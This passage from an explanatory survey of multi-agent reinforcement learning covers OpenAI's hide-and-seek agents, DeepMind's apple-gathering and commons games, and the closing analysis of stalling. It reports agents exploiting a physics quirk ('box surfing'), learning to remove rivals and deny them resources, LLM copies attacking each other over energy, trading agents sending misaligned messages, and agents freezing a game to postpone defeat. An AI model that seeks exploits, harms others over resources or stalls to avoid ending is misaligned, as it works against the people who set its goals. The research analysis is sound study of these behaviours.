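McGrath and colleagues' method finds correlations, so it cannot show that the network uses a concept to reach its evaluation. They also examined the network without AlphaZero's look-ahead search, and some sacrifices may depend on that search. A more direct test would take positions where AlphaZero sacrifices a piece, change them so that the sacrifice no longer brings compensation, and check whether AlphaZero then keeps the piece.

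AlphaZero often sacrificed material while the game was still undecided, so its sacrifices do not show saturation. It gave up material for other advantages that it evaluated as more likely to win. By contrast, in the endgames where AlphaGo played slack moves, extra points had almost no effect on the result. Neither program kept material or points merely because it had learned to gather them.

### Games in which gains compound

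Go and chess have no economy like StarCraft II's. A Go player gets one stone per turn however many points they hold, and capturing a knight in chess does not produce new pieces. Agents' readiness to give up points or material in board games may therefore be weak evidence of how agents behave in games where an early gain keeps growing.

Board games do reward some investment. A strong group of stones in Go helps in later fights, an extra pawn in chess can become a queen, and AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices are also investments. But none of these multiplies from turn to turn as a workforce does, so the objection has some merit.

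Compounding delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. In the 20-turn worker game described earlier, every new worker after turn 16 made the final army smaller, so an agent trained to win had reason to stop buying them. But even with saturation, an agent in such a game can build a very large economy and still win. If the rival is certain to have 200 soldiers, a player who stops buying workers after turn 10 and one who continues through turn 19 would both win, the first with 35 workers and the second with 258.

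Uncertainty about the rival narrows the range. If the rival might have 500 soldiers, the player must stop after turn 14, 15 or 16 to be sure of winning, with between 85 and 132 workers. AlphaStar had its surplus workers on its first base, early in games, before the result was decided. A larger lead was still useful at that stage, as in the early columns of the Go table, so saturation gives no reason to expect fewer workers there.

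Indifference can also have opposite effects in the two kinds of game, so it could explain both a shrinking lead in Go and a growing hoard in StarCraft II. Most moves in a Go endgame give up points compared with the best one, so a program that no longer benefits from points tends to lose some. Workers in a strategy game keep mining unless someone stops them, so an agent that no longer benefits from minerals may pile them up.

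Researchers could test whether agents are indifferent to surplus resources or have learned to hoard them by training them to win a strategy game, then making the surplus slightly harmful once the result is nearly certain. For example, each unit of unspent resources could slow the army down a little. An indifferent agent should spend or discard the surplus after a little more training. If an agent kept gathering even as it began to lose games as a result, that would suggest a learned tendency to hoard, which AlphaGo's endgames give no reason to expect.

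## How did hide-and-seek agents come to lock tools away from their opponents?

In Go and chess, a move that takes something from the opponent usually improves the player's own position too, so it is hard to separate acquisition from denial. The distinction was clearer in a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in 2019. The hiding team learned to drag ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The hiders had no use for the ramps, but the seekers had learned to climb over walls with them.

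### The rules and the reward

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. At least three of the boxes were elongated, which made them useful as walls. The arena's fixed walls and rooms had a new random layout each game. An agent could move, grab the nearest object in front of it and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

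Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and neither team earned any reward. On each of the other 144 steps, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. A team's total reward for a game could therefore range from −144 to 144.

Agents also received −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that the arena originally had no boundary, and that hiders would grab a wall and run backwards behind it for the rest of the game.

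The rules made denial easy because hiders had 96 steps alone with every object and could lock objects so that seekers could never unlock them. The reward itself did not refer to boxes, ramps or locks.

### How each strategy made the next one pay

The agents started from random behaviour and learned by self-play. Their strategies changed in six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Total episodes played |
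|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls and hide inside | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | about 380 million |
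| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building the fort | about 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

At first, ramps were of little use to either team. Seekers could find hiders by running around, so a hider who locked a ramp was wasting preparation time. Ramps became useful once hiders began enclosing themselves in a ring of locked boxes. Seekers who only ran around then lost a point on every step, and they needed a ramp to climb over the boxes.

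If a seeker uses a ramp to get into the fort 60 steps after the preparation phase and keeps the hiders in view from then on, the hiders earn 60 points and then lose 84, for a total of −24 instead of 144. Locking the ramp away beforehand would therefore raise the hiders' score by 168 points and lower the seekers' by the same amount. Before the seekers learned to use ramps, locking one away gained the hiders almost nothing.

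Hiders also gave up little by denying seekers the ramps. Preparation steps carried no reward, so hiders lost no points by using them to deal with ramps. They lost only time for building the fort, and a team that finished its fort early had no other use for the remaining steps. The benefit came much later, but the agents had a discount factor of 0.998, so a point 110 steps away still counted as 0.80 of an immediate point.

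Seekers could still climb a ramp that the hiders had locked in place. After another 270 million episodes, they learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. This worked because a quirk of the physics let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was gripping. Seekers could now use any unlocked box to get into the fort, so the hiders learned to lock all the boxes.

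The hiders took some 70 to 80 million episodes to learn to lock the boxes, compared with about 10 million to learn ramp defence. One likely reason is that they gained little by locking only some of the boxes. There were as many as nine boxes but only two ramps, and a seeker needed just one unlocked box. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

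In surf defence, hiders needed every lock because seekers could surf on any box left unlocked. Hiders built forts from only two or three boxes, so in an arena with nine, they locked at least six that they did not need for shelter. Someone who had never seen box surfing might well call this hoarding.

### Evidence that the ramps were locked to deny them

Baker and colleagues ran the training three times from different random starting points. They tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many of each the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and by the end of the game. The number of locked boxes is an ambiguous measure of denial because hiders also used locked boxes as walls. It rose when hiders began building forts, and rose again during preparation when they began defending against surfing. A ramp locked far from the fort is a clearer sign of denial because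 it isn't also serving as a wall.

The order of events is good evidence that hiders locked ramps because of how seekers used them. Ramps and locks were available from the first episode. Hiders had been locking boxes for about 75 million episodes before seekers learned to use ramps, and they began regularly defending ramps only after that, within about 10 million episodes. A general habit of locking things would probably have spread to ramps earlier. A better test would be to train hiders against seekers that cannot climb and see whether ramp locking still becomes common.

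Hiders learned to keep the ramp from the seekers even in a simpler version of the game, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The arena had a single room in one corner, with one or two doors, and contained two boxes and one ramp. The hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with the boxes.

When defending against surfing, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues read this as division of labour, but the increase doesn't show that the hiders coordinated, since two working independently would also be expected to lock more boxes than one. Per hider, teams of three locked less than half as many boxes as a lone hider, perhaps because they got in each other's way or ran out of boxes. Better evidence of coordination comes from the single-room game, where one hider brought in the ramp while another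 dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over.

### What the agents needed in order to learn it

Ramp defence did not appear in every version of the game. Baker and colleagues removed sources of variety from the arenas and counted how many of the six stages still appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
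| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Walls made the most difference. With random walls, even one hider against one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of up to three still reached ramp defence, but lone hiders did not. In two of the lone-hider versions, the hider ran away and used a box as a moving shield.

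Without walls, a fort needs boxes on every side, which is a lot of work for one hider in 96 steps. If nobody builds a fort, a ramp is of little use to a seeker, so a hider gains little by taking it away. On this reading, the lone hiders never learned denial because the earlier behaviors that would have made it worthwhile never appeared. The table can't rule out that they needed more training, since the researchers kept the amount of experience per update the same throughout.

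The amount of experience per update did matter. In the default setup, the algorithm learned from batches of 64,000 snippets of play, each ten steps long, and the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. That is somewhat more than the 110 million episodes in the main account. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 snippets, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of episodes, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work.

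Success also depended on the value function, which forecasts reward during training, as in AlphaStar. It normally received information about the whole arena. When the researchers limited it to what the agent could see, the agents never progressed beyond ramp use on the same computing budget. This may be because a hider inside a fort cannot see whether the ramps at the edge are locked. Without that information, the value function would not reliably distinguish a safe fort from one that seekers are about to enter, so it would assign little value to having locked the ramps.

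Sharing locks within a team also helped. When teammates could not undo each other's locks, training could require much more play.

### Hiders that guarded food, or ignored it

Baker and colleagues also tried versions of the game with food, which show more clearly when the agents pursued a resource and when they did not.

The first version placed five food pellets near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet could give the hiders an extra point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and one was close enough to eat it. Hiders learned to lock the ramps at the boundary and build their fort around the pellets. Their food consumption rose as they learned to build forts, levelled off when seekers began using ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against the ramps. Enclosing the food is not surprising, since it carried a reward. Locking the ramps still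 earned the hiders nothing directly, but it now protected their food reward as well as their reward for staying hidden.

In a second version, a single food pellet vanished when a hider came close to it, and another appeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, the three hiders had to enclose the whole square with eight elongated boxes. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to do this after about 15 billion samples of play. When the sides were a fifth as long, learning took 45 billion samples. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

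The largest square still covered only a sixteenth of the arena's area, but its perimeter was as long as one side of the arena. To enclose it, each of the eight boxes would have had to span at least an eighth of that length, compared with a tenth for the middle-sized square. If the boxes were too short, the hiders were right to give up on the food. Otherwise, they may have failed only because they never built a complete large fort by chance and so never learned how much reward it would bring. The researchers could have checked by starting a game with a large fort already built and measuring how much more reward the hiders received.

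In a third version, the food protection game, 50 pellets were spread over a large central square. Every pellet that a seeker collected earned each of the two seekers 3 points and lost each of the three hiders 3 points. Hiders gained nothing from food, so the best they could do was keep the seekers from eating any. Only the hiders could move during the preparation phase, the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they could not move for the last 60. After the preparation phase, they also lost a point whenever they were too close to the outer wall, a rule the researchers added to keep them near the food.

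After about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap once the others were clear. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

Trapping the seekers took a shorter wall than fencing in all the food. A fence around the food would have been more than two and a half times as long as one side of the arena, and the hiders had only seven boxes to build it with. They could close off a corner with a short barrier because the arena's walls formed the other two sides. The trap also kept working during the last 60 steps, when the hiders could no longer stand guard.

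Hiders learned the trap with or without the wall penalty, but the penalty affected how soon they learned it and what form it took. Without the penalty, they learned it twice as fast, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and hiders pushed the seekers with a long box so they could stay near the middle themselves.

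### Agents rewarded for novelty

Another possibility is that any agent that spends long enough among movable objects will end up moving and locking them in similar ways. Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had the same kind of body and objects but were rewarded for novelty. The reward for the *N*th encounter with a given state of the arena was 0.1/√N, so the first was worth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01.

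These agents' behavior depended on what counted as a new state. When only the positions of the boxes counted, a lone agent moved around widely and pushed boxes a long way. When the boxes' rotation and speed counted too, it moved them much less. It moved them even less when the state included all the information a hide-and-seek agent receives, probably because it could then produce a new state without touching a box. A different novelty reward, based on how badly one network predicted the output of a fixed random network, did slightly better with the full information.

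OpenAI describes the novelty-seeking agents as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", whereas hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This suggests that being able to move boxes and being rewarded for it are not enough to produce forts or ramp defence. The comparison is imperfect because the agents rewarded for novelty had no opponents to hide from and started in a quarter of the arena. The researchers also compared how far agents and boxes moved, rather than how often the agents locked ramps.

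### Did other researchers get the same result?

Other researchers have reproduced the first four stages, but the reports give less support for the last two. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors, describes a reproduction that used the original environment settings, network and learning parameters. Its agents progressed from chasing to locking boxes, then to using ramps, and then to locking ramps. Training reached ramp locking up to five times faster than OpenAI's. The reproduction was not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both studies.

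The SRL team also doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the game, so the hiders had a larger area to search. The hiders still learned to lock the ramps, although training took nearly twice as long with the same computing resources.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used the single-room game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders learned either to bring the ramp into the room or to push it far from the wall and lock it. Hiders can therefore learn to keep the ramp from the seeker with only one box and one ramp in the game, provided the box can close the door.

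Such experiments now take much less computing time. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the environment to run on a graphics processor at over 1.9 million steps per second. At that speed, a single processor would simulate the 31.7 billion steps that OpenAI's agents took to reach ramp defence in about four and a half hours, not counting the time needed for learning. It would now be practical to train hiders against seekers that cannot climb, and to repeat the run many more than three times.

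### Did the hiders intend to disarm the seekers?

Baker and colleagues write that the hiders "intentionally modify their environment". They show that the changes helped the hiders, but they did not test whether the hiders locked ramps because they predicted what seekers would do with them.

The history of training suggests that the first ramp defence did not come from foresight. A hider that understood ramps and expected seekers to use them could have locked them as soon as it had a fort. But the hiders did not learn to lock ramps until about 10 million episodes after seekers had learned to break in with them.

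The hiders learned to lock the ramps by trial and error, without explicit look-ahead, although a fully trained hider looks far-sighted because it locks them before any seeker has moved. The apple-gathering agents described earlier learned to deny their rivals food in the same way, without any evident plan.

Igor Mordatch, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that although the behaviour seemed humanlike, it was unclear whether the agents' knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. Bowen Baker, also on the team, told the magazine that the agents were far from anything the team would consider intelligent or sentient. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not involved, asked whether such work produces agents fitted to one niche, as evolution does, or agents that can solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The team tested its agents on new tasks and got mixed results.

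After training, researchers could test for planning by taking away the seekers' ability to climb and making this change visible to the hiders. If the hiders stopped spending preparation time on ramps in the next game, that would be some evidence that they had represented what ramps were for. The evidence would be stronger if training had never included seekers that could not climb.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to such a test. Drones trained with sparse competitive rewards began to block each other. In one real-world race, a block forced a drone to the outside and into a gate frame. The trained drone also flew faster against an active opponent, averaging 5.9 metres per second and passing the final gate at 8.3. After the opponent had crashed, it averaged 5.3 and passed the gate at 5.4.

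The drone made this adjustment without retraining, so its behaviour depended on whether it still had a rival. It was therefore not following a fixed routine, but it may have learned a simple rule, such as slowing down when the other drone is on the ground. The comparison is also about speed rather than blocking.

Agents built on pretrained models may offer another kind of evidence, because they write down what they have learned. In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider plays against one seeker, and the hider prepares the arena before the seeker's turn. Both act by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each agent adds lessons to a "playbook" that it receives in the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to climb over a wall by round 10.

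The paper warns against comparing these figures directly with OpenAI's millions of episodes, since a pretrained model starts with much information about walls and ramps, and its training data may have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment. The reported milestones stop at ramp use, and hiders have not yet been shown taking the ramp away. If they do, their playbooks may contain a reason for it, such as a note that seekers use ramps to get over walls. Researchers could then delete the note, or replace it with one saying that the seeker cannot climb, and see whether the next hider still moves the ramp.

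## When do agents sharing a scarce resource learn to drive each other off?

In hide-and-seek, whatever hurt the seekers helped the hiders, so the reward made denial worthwhile. When an agent scores only what it collects, driving off a rival helps it only if that leaves it more to collect. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published two studies of how agents learn in this situation. In 2026, researchers were still using versions of the games from these studies.

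### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, the apple game described earlier, hitting a rival twice with a beam removes it for a set time but earns no points. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in each version of the game for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

Agents used the beam most where apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

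A made-up example shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent needs 10 steps to line up its two hits and gives up 0.1 apples per step. If the rival then stays away for 25 steps, leaving the agent an extra 0.1 apples per step, the agent loses 1 apple and gains 2.5. If the rival is back after 5 steps, the agent gains only 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. And if apples grow back faster than the agent can pick them up, the agent gains nothing from the rival's absence, however long it lasts.

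Leibo and colleagues also found that agents that discounted future rewards less were more aggressive, probably because an agent gets the extra apples only after its rival has gone. With γ = 0.99, the agent in the example loses 0.96 and gains 2.01 by removing its rival for 25 steps. With γ = 0.9, it loses 0.65 and gains 0.32, so it should leave its rival alone. Where apples were most plentiful, even the agents that discounted least did not learn to attack.

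Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. The researchers think this is because extra experience helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and when one touches it, every hunter within a certain distance gets a reward. The reward is larger if both are within that distance. Agents hunted together more when this bonus was bigger or the distance was greater. They either met up before hunting, or one found the prey and waited for the other. Agents with larger networks made fewer captures alone.

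Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, that is aggression, because an aggressive agent has to hit a moving target while a peaceful one can almost ignore its rival. In Wolfpack, it is hunting together, which takes coordination. If they are right, the Gathering result is no reason to expect more capable agents to be more aggressive in general. They did not test the explanation directly. One test would be to give agents in Gathering a beam that aims itself, which should make small networks about as aggressive as large ones if the explanation is correct.

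Some of the aggression in Gathering was also a sensible response to an aggressive rival. The researchers paired agents trained in peaceful versions of the game with agents trained in hostile ones and recorded the scores. In most versions where individual and joint interests conflicted, the scores formed a prisoner's dilemma: each agent scored higher by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but two peaceful agents scored higher than two aggressive ones. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent never got against an aggressive one.

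### The commons game

An apple in Gathering always grows back, so two greedy agents cannot ruin their food supply. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, designed a game in which they can. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
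|---|---|---|
| more than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| none | 0 | never |

An agent that strips a patch bare loses it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents again have a beam, and one hit removes the target for 25 steps.

The researchers first trained an agent alone on a small map, where a player moving at random would sometimes eat all the apples. The agent learned to harvest with restraint and came close to the best possible route. It got no reward for conserving apples, but it alone benefited from those it left.

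That incentive weakens when agents share the apples. Suppose that eating the last apple in a patch gives 1 point now but prevents 5 apples from growing there later. A lone agent loses 4 points overall by eating it. If 12 agents share the patch equally, the one that eats the apple gains 1 point and loses only its twelfth of the later apples, about 0.4 points. If it holds back, another agent may eat the apple anyway.

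Individual scores can hide what is happening to a group, so Perolat and colleagues followed four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that all the agents together collect per step.
- Equality is 1 when every agent collects the same amount and close to 0 when one agent collects nearly everything. (It is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes.)
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A low value means that they ate early and then ran out.
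- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to waiting out a removal.

On a large open map, the group went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and ate what they found. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at finding apples that they destroyed the supply. At the worst point, the apples were gone about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they acted at random.

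From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and peace declined. Agents learned to remove rivals when apples were very scarce and take the apples those rivals would have eaten, then gradually began doing so when apples were more plentiful. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their starting levels because repeated removals left fewer agents eating at any one time. This took a great deal of fighting, since keeping half of a group of 12 out of play for a whole episode would take 240 removals.

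Perolat and colleagues repeated the training without the beam. Sustainability was much lower, and agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that removing rivals saved the apples, and that the agents had not simply learned to eat less. It doesn't suggest that they fought to conserve apples, since getting to eat a removed rival's share is enough reason to fight.

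The researchers then compared groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent that used it did better than one that did not, whatever the rest of the group did. But the group collected the most when seven of its members did not use it. Some removal therefore helped the group, but each agent's own incentive led to more removal than was best for the group.

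### Taking over a territory

Removing a rival anywhere on the map leaves more apples for every remaining agent, but an agent can keep more of the benefit by holding one area and removing whoever enters. To test whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of 12 agents. Over repeated training runs, that agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It generally kept the apples in its territory growing, while the other 11 stripped most of the remaining map.

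Inside its territory, the armed agent was in much the same position as the agent trained alone, and it showed similar restraint. People have also solved the problem of sharing a resource by dividing it up, and Perolat and colleagues cite examples from fisheries and laboratory games.

In that test, only one agent had the beam. Another experiment gave it to all 12 agents and varied the walls. When each apple-rich area had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area took most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if the areas were equally good, but never did if apples were denser in one area. Learning first gave no such advantage when there were extra entrances or no walls.

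### Fines instead of removal: Harvest and Cleanup

Another DeepMind team changed what the beam did in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). They studied groups of five agents in two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In both, a hit now costs the target 50 points and the shooter 1, and the target stays in play. Harvest is a version of the commons game. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents leave it to clear waste from the water supply, and each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow.

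A rival can keep eating after it is fined, so the shooter gains apples only if the fine changes where the rival goes or what it eats. Agents rewarded only for their own points did badly in both games.

The researchers then gave some agents an extra penalty for having collected less than others recently. They call this disadvantageous inequity aversion and compare it to envy. At the strength that worked best, an agent that trails one of its four companions by 2 points loses 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 points per step. By giving up 1 point, it can fine that companion 50 points, which puts the companion far behind and removes the penalty for a while. In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that ate too much. The group still lost a large part of its gains to fines.

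Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for eating doesn't teach it to clean. A penalty for being ahead of others worked better. When all five agents had this penalty, two of them regularly cleaned.

Hughes and colleagues also tried a much simpler game that separates denial from competition over food. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can't reach the richer one's apples, but it can press a button that destroys those that remain. Envious agents used the button, while agents that cared only about their own points did not. Pressing it brought no apples, so the penalty for trailing was the only reason to do it.

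### Walls, rooms and permanent removal

DeepMind later collected versions of these games in Melting Pot, a suite for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar companions. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, report what agents scored among the companions they had trained with. In three versions of the commons game for 16 players, the main difference is how easily agents can defend the apples. The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, first on their own scores and then on the group's average:

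| Map | Trained on own score | Trained on group average | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 16 | 51–66 | 30 |
| Rooms that one agent can defend | 51–99 | 17–28 | 0.3 |
| Rooms that need two defenders | 19–21 | 20–45 | 0.2 |

On open ground, selfish agents trained for a billion steps collected about half as many apples per agent in an average episode as agents moving at random. In rooms that one agent could defend, they collected far more than random agents and also more than agents trained to raise the group's average. When a room needed two defenders, selfish agents lost most of that advantage.

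The scores don't show how often agents fired, but the paper says that agents with a room of their own can learn to remove intruders as they come down the corridor, which then lets them leave apples to grow back. The paper also mentions that an agent has trouble learning which of its actions helped when its reward depends on what 15 others did. This general problem may explain the low scores of agents trained on the group average.

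Fighting over a shared resource does not reliably preserve it. Fighting eventually restored the harvest in the 2017 commons game, but the results on Melting Pot's open map are less hopeful. Apples grow back more slowly in Melting Pot, with at most a 2.5% chance per step, and more agents share them. Either difference might prevent a recovery. *Gossip Agents* (Yutong Wu, 2026) reports a similarly discouraging result for ten agents trained in a version of Harvest with a removal beam. Their average return peaked at about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the map.

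Fighting also doesn't help when agents must work to keep the resource available. In Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, selfish agents could remove one another for 50 steps, yet all three algorithms scored 0, since removing a rival leaves more apples for the others only if there are apples to collect. Recent work still separates these two kinds of problem. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), for example, contrasts games where a few agents give something up to provide a benefit for everyone with games where every agent is tempted to take too much. It uses a four-player Gathering game for the latter and still applies the 2017 social measures. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer and faster test suite, also includes common-pool games.

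Two other Melting Pot games have no apples, and the agents compete directly for territory. Nine players claim pieces of wall by colouring them. After 100 steps, a claimed piece starts to earn an average of 1 point per 100 steps, so a piece claimed at the start and held throughout a 1,000-step episode earns about 9 points. Anyone hit by the beam is out for the rest of the episode and loses every claim. Two hits on a piece of wall destroy it for everyone.

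Permanent removal should make attacks very tempting if the reasoning from Gathering applies. But in one version of the game, the players start in separate rooms, and each can earn points from the walls around it without leaving. Two of the selfish algorithms averaged 220 and 236 points there, compared with 61 and 77 on an open map. The third averaged only 54 in the rooms, slightly less than its 63 on the open map. The maps may differ in how much there is to claim, so comparing the algorithms within the rooms is more informative than comparing the maps. The results in the rooms suggest that a layout can make peace easy without guaranteeing that agents learn it. When one player leaves its room to invade another, it leaves its own walls undefended, which gives its neighbours a reason to invade as well.

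### Reputation as a restraint

In the main experiment, Wu tried to get agents to show restraint without excluding one another. Agents assigned each other reputations based on what they saw. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. It rose if the agent stood next to such an apple and left it alone. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation carried no penalty.

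With reputations, the average return rose above 110, more than double the return without them, and agents spent less time out of play. Agents still removed each other, but more selectively. When all agents pooled their opinions, they aimed most accurately at those with bad reputations and collected the most apples, but shared them less equally. Wu suggests that an agent everyone knows as an offender may be removed so often that it has little chance to repair its reputation.

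These agents had a strong incentive to behave well, because each received its reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as extra reward on every step. Over 1,000 steps, even a reputation of 0.2 would add 200 points, more than an agent typically earned from apples. The experiment therefore shows that designers can reduce fighting by rewarding agents for good reputations. It provides little evidence about whether agents rewarded only for apples would learn to maintain good reputations.

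### Scarcity among language-model agents

Researchers have recently studied the same question in language models, which already have habits from earlier training. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two copies of a model next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. The prompt gave the agents no goal, and each could attack the other and take its energy, share its own, move or wait.

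GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. GPT-4.1 and two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, every model faced the same choices and consequences, so scarcity alone cannot explain why some attacked and others shared.

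Evidence from a less extreme setting is weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned message. When other models judged the messages, the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Agents low on stock may have misled others to obtain goods, or just checked their facts less carefully.

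Agents can crowd one another out of a resource even when they cannot remove one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had AI agents repeatedly decide whether to try for a resource of limited capacity, without knowing the limit or the number of rivals. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and using a mixture of models each made overload worse. The risk of overload was lower when the agents formed factions. The worsening overload resembles the second phase of the commons game, in which each agent became better at getting food but the group ended up with less.

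### What turned denial on and off

Whether agents learned to drive each other off depended on how much more they could collect with a rival out of the way. This explains why two games from 2017 gave different results. In Gathering, agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful enough, but in the commons game they learned to fight even when there were plenty of apples. Eating an apple in Gathering had no effect on later ones, while in the commons game it slowed the growth of apples nearby, so a rival reduced what an agent could collect long before the food ran out.

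Agents did not always learn to drive off a rival, even when it reduced how much they could collect. The removal had to last long enough to make up for the time spent aiming. The agent also had to value future apples enough and become skilled enough with the beam to discover that attacking was worthwhile. In the commons game, agents stopped using the beam early in training and resumed only after they had created a shortage.

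Walls with a single entrance made it easier for an agent to exclude others and let it keep the harvest. They also removed much of the reason to overharvest, which is why the same selfish training gave such different results in open areas and walled rooms.

Agents rewarded only for their own apples did not destroy a rival's apples when they had nothing to gain. With an added penalty for trailing, they destroyed the rival's apples even though they still could not collect them. Rewarding agents for how they compare with one another can therefore give them a motive for denial even without a shared resource.

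## Why do some agents stall rather than lose, and others die on purpose?

An agent hit by the beam in Gathering missed some steps and then came back. Losing a match or a last life is more serious, because the agent can earn nothing afterwards. One calculation can explain both why some game-playing programs have frozen a game just before defeat and why others have let an enemy kill them when they could easily have escaped.

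### When it pays to postpone the end

Suppose an agent can end the episode now for a final reward E, or put off the end while receiving r per step. Waiting n steps and then ending is worth

r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿE

This exceeds E whenever r/(1 − γ), the value of continuing forever, exceeds E. The condition doesn't depend on the number of steps, so if waiting one step is worthwhile, waiting longer is better. More generally, an agent does best to postpone the end when the discounted value of continuing exceeds the value of ending.

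With γ = 0.99, going on forever is worth 100 times the reward per step:

| Reward per step | Reward at the end | Value of going on forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | stall |
| −0.005 | −1 | −0.5 | stall |
| −0.02 | −1 | −2 | lose at once |
| −0.1 | 0 | −10 | end at once |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | win at once |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | never finish |

In the first row, each step of delay shrinks the discounted loss, and pausing forever brings no penalty. In the fourth row, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step it stays in the game and none for leaving, so it should leave immediately.

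Whether an agent gains by stalling depends partly on discounting. With γ = 1, a certain loss reduces the return by the same amount whenever it comes, so an agent trained without discounting, as AlphaStar was, gains from a delay only if the delay might change the result.

Both r and E also depend on how well the agent plays. Continuing may have a high value for an expert but a negative value for a beginner, so an agent can learn to stop playing before it has learned to play well.

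### Pausing before a defeat

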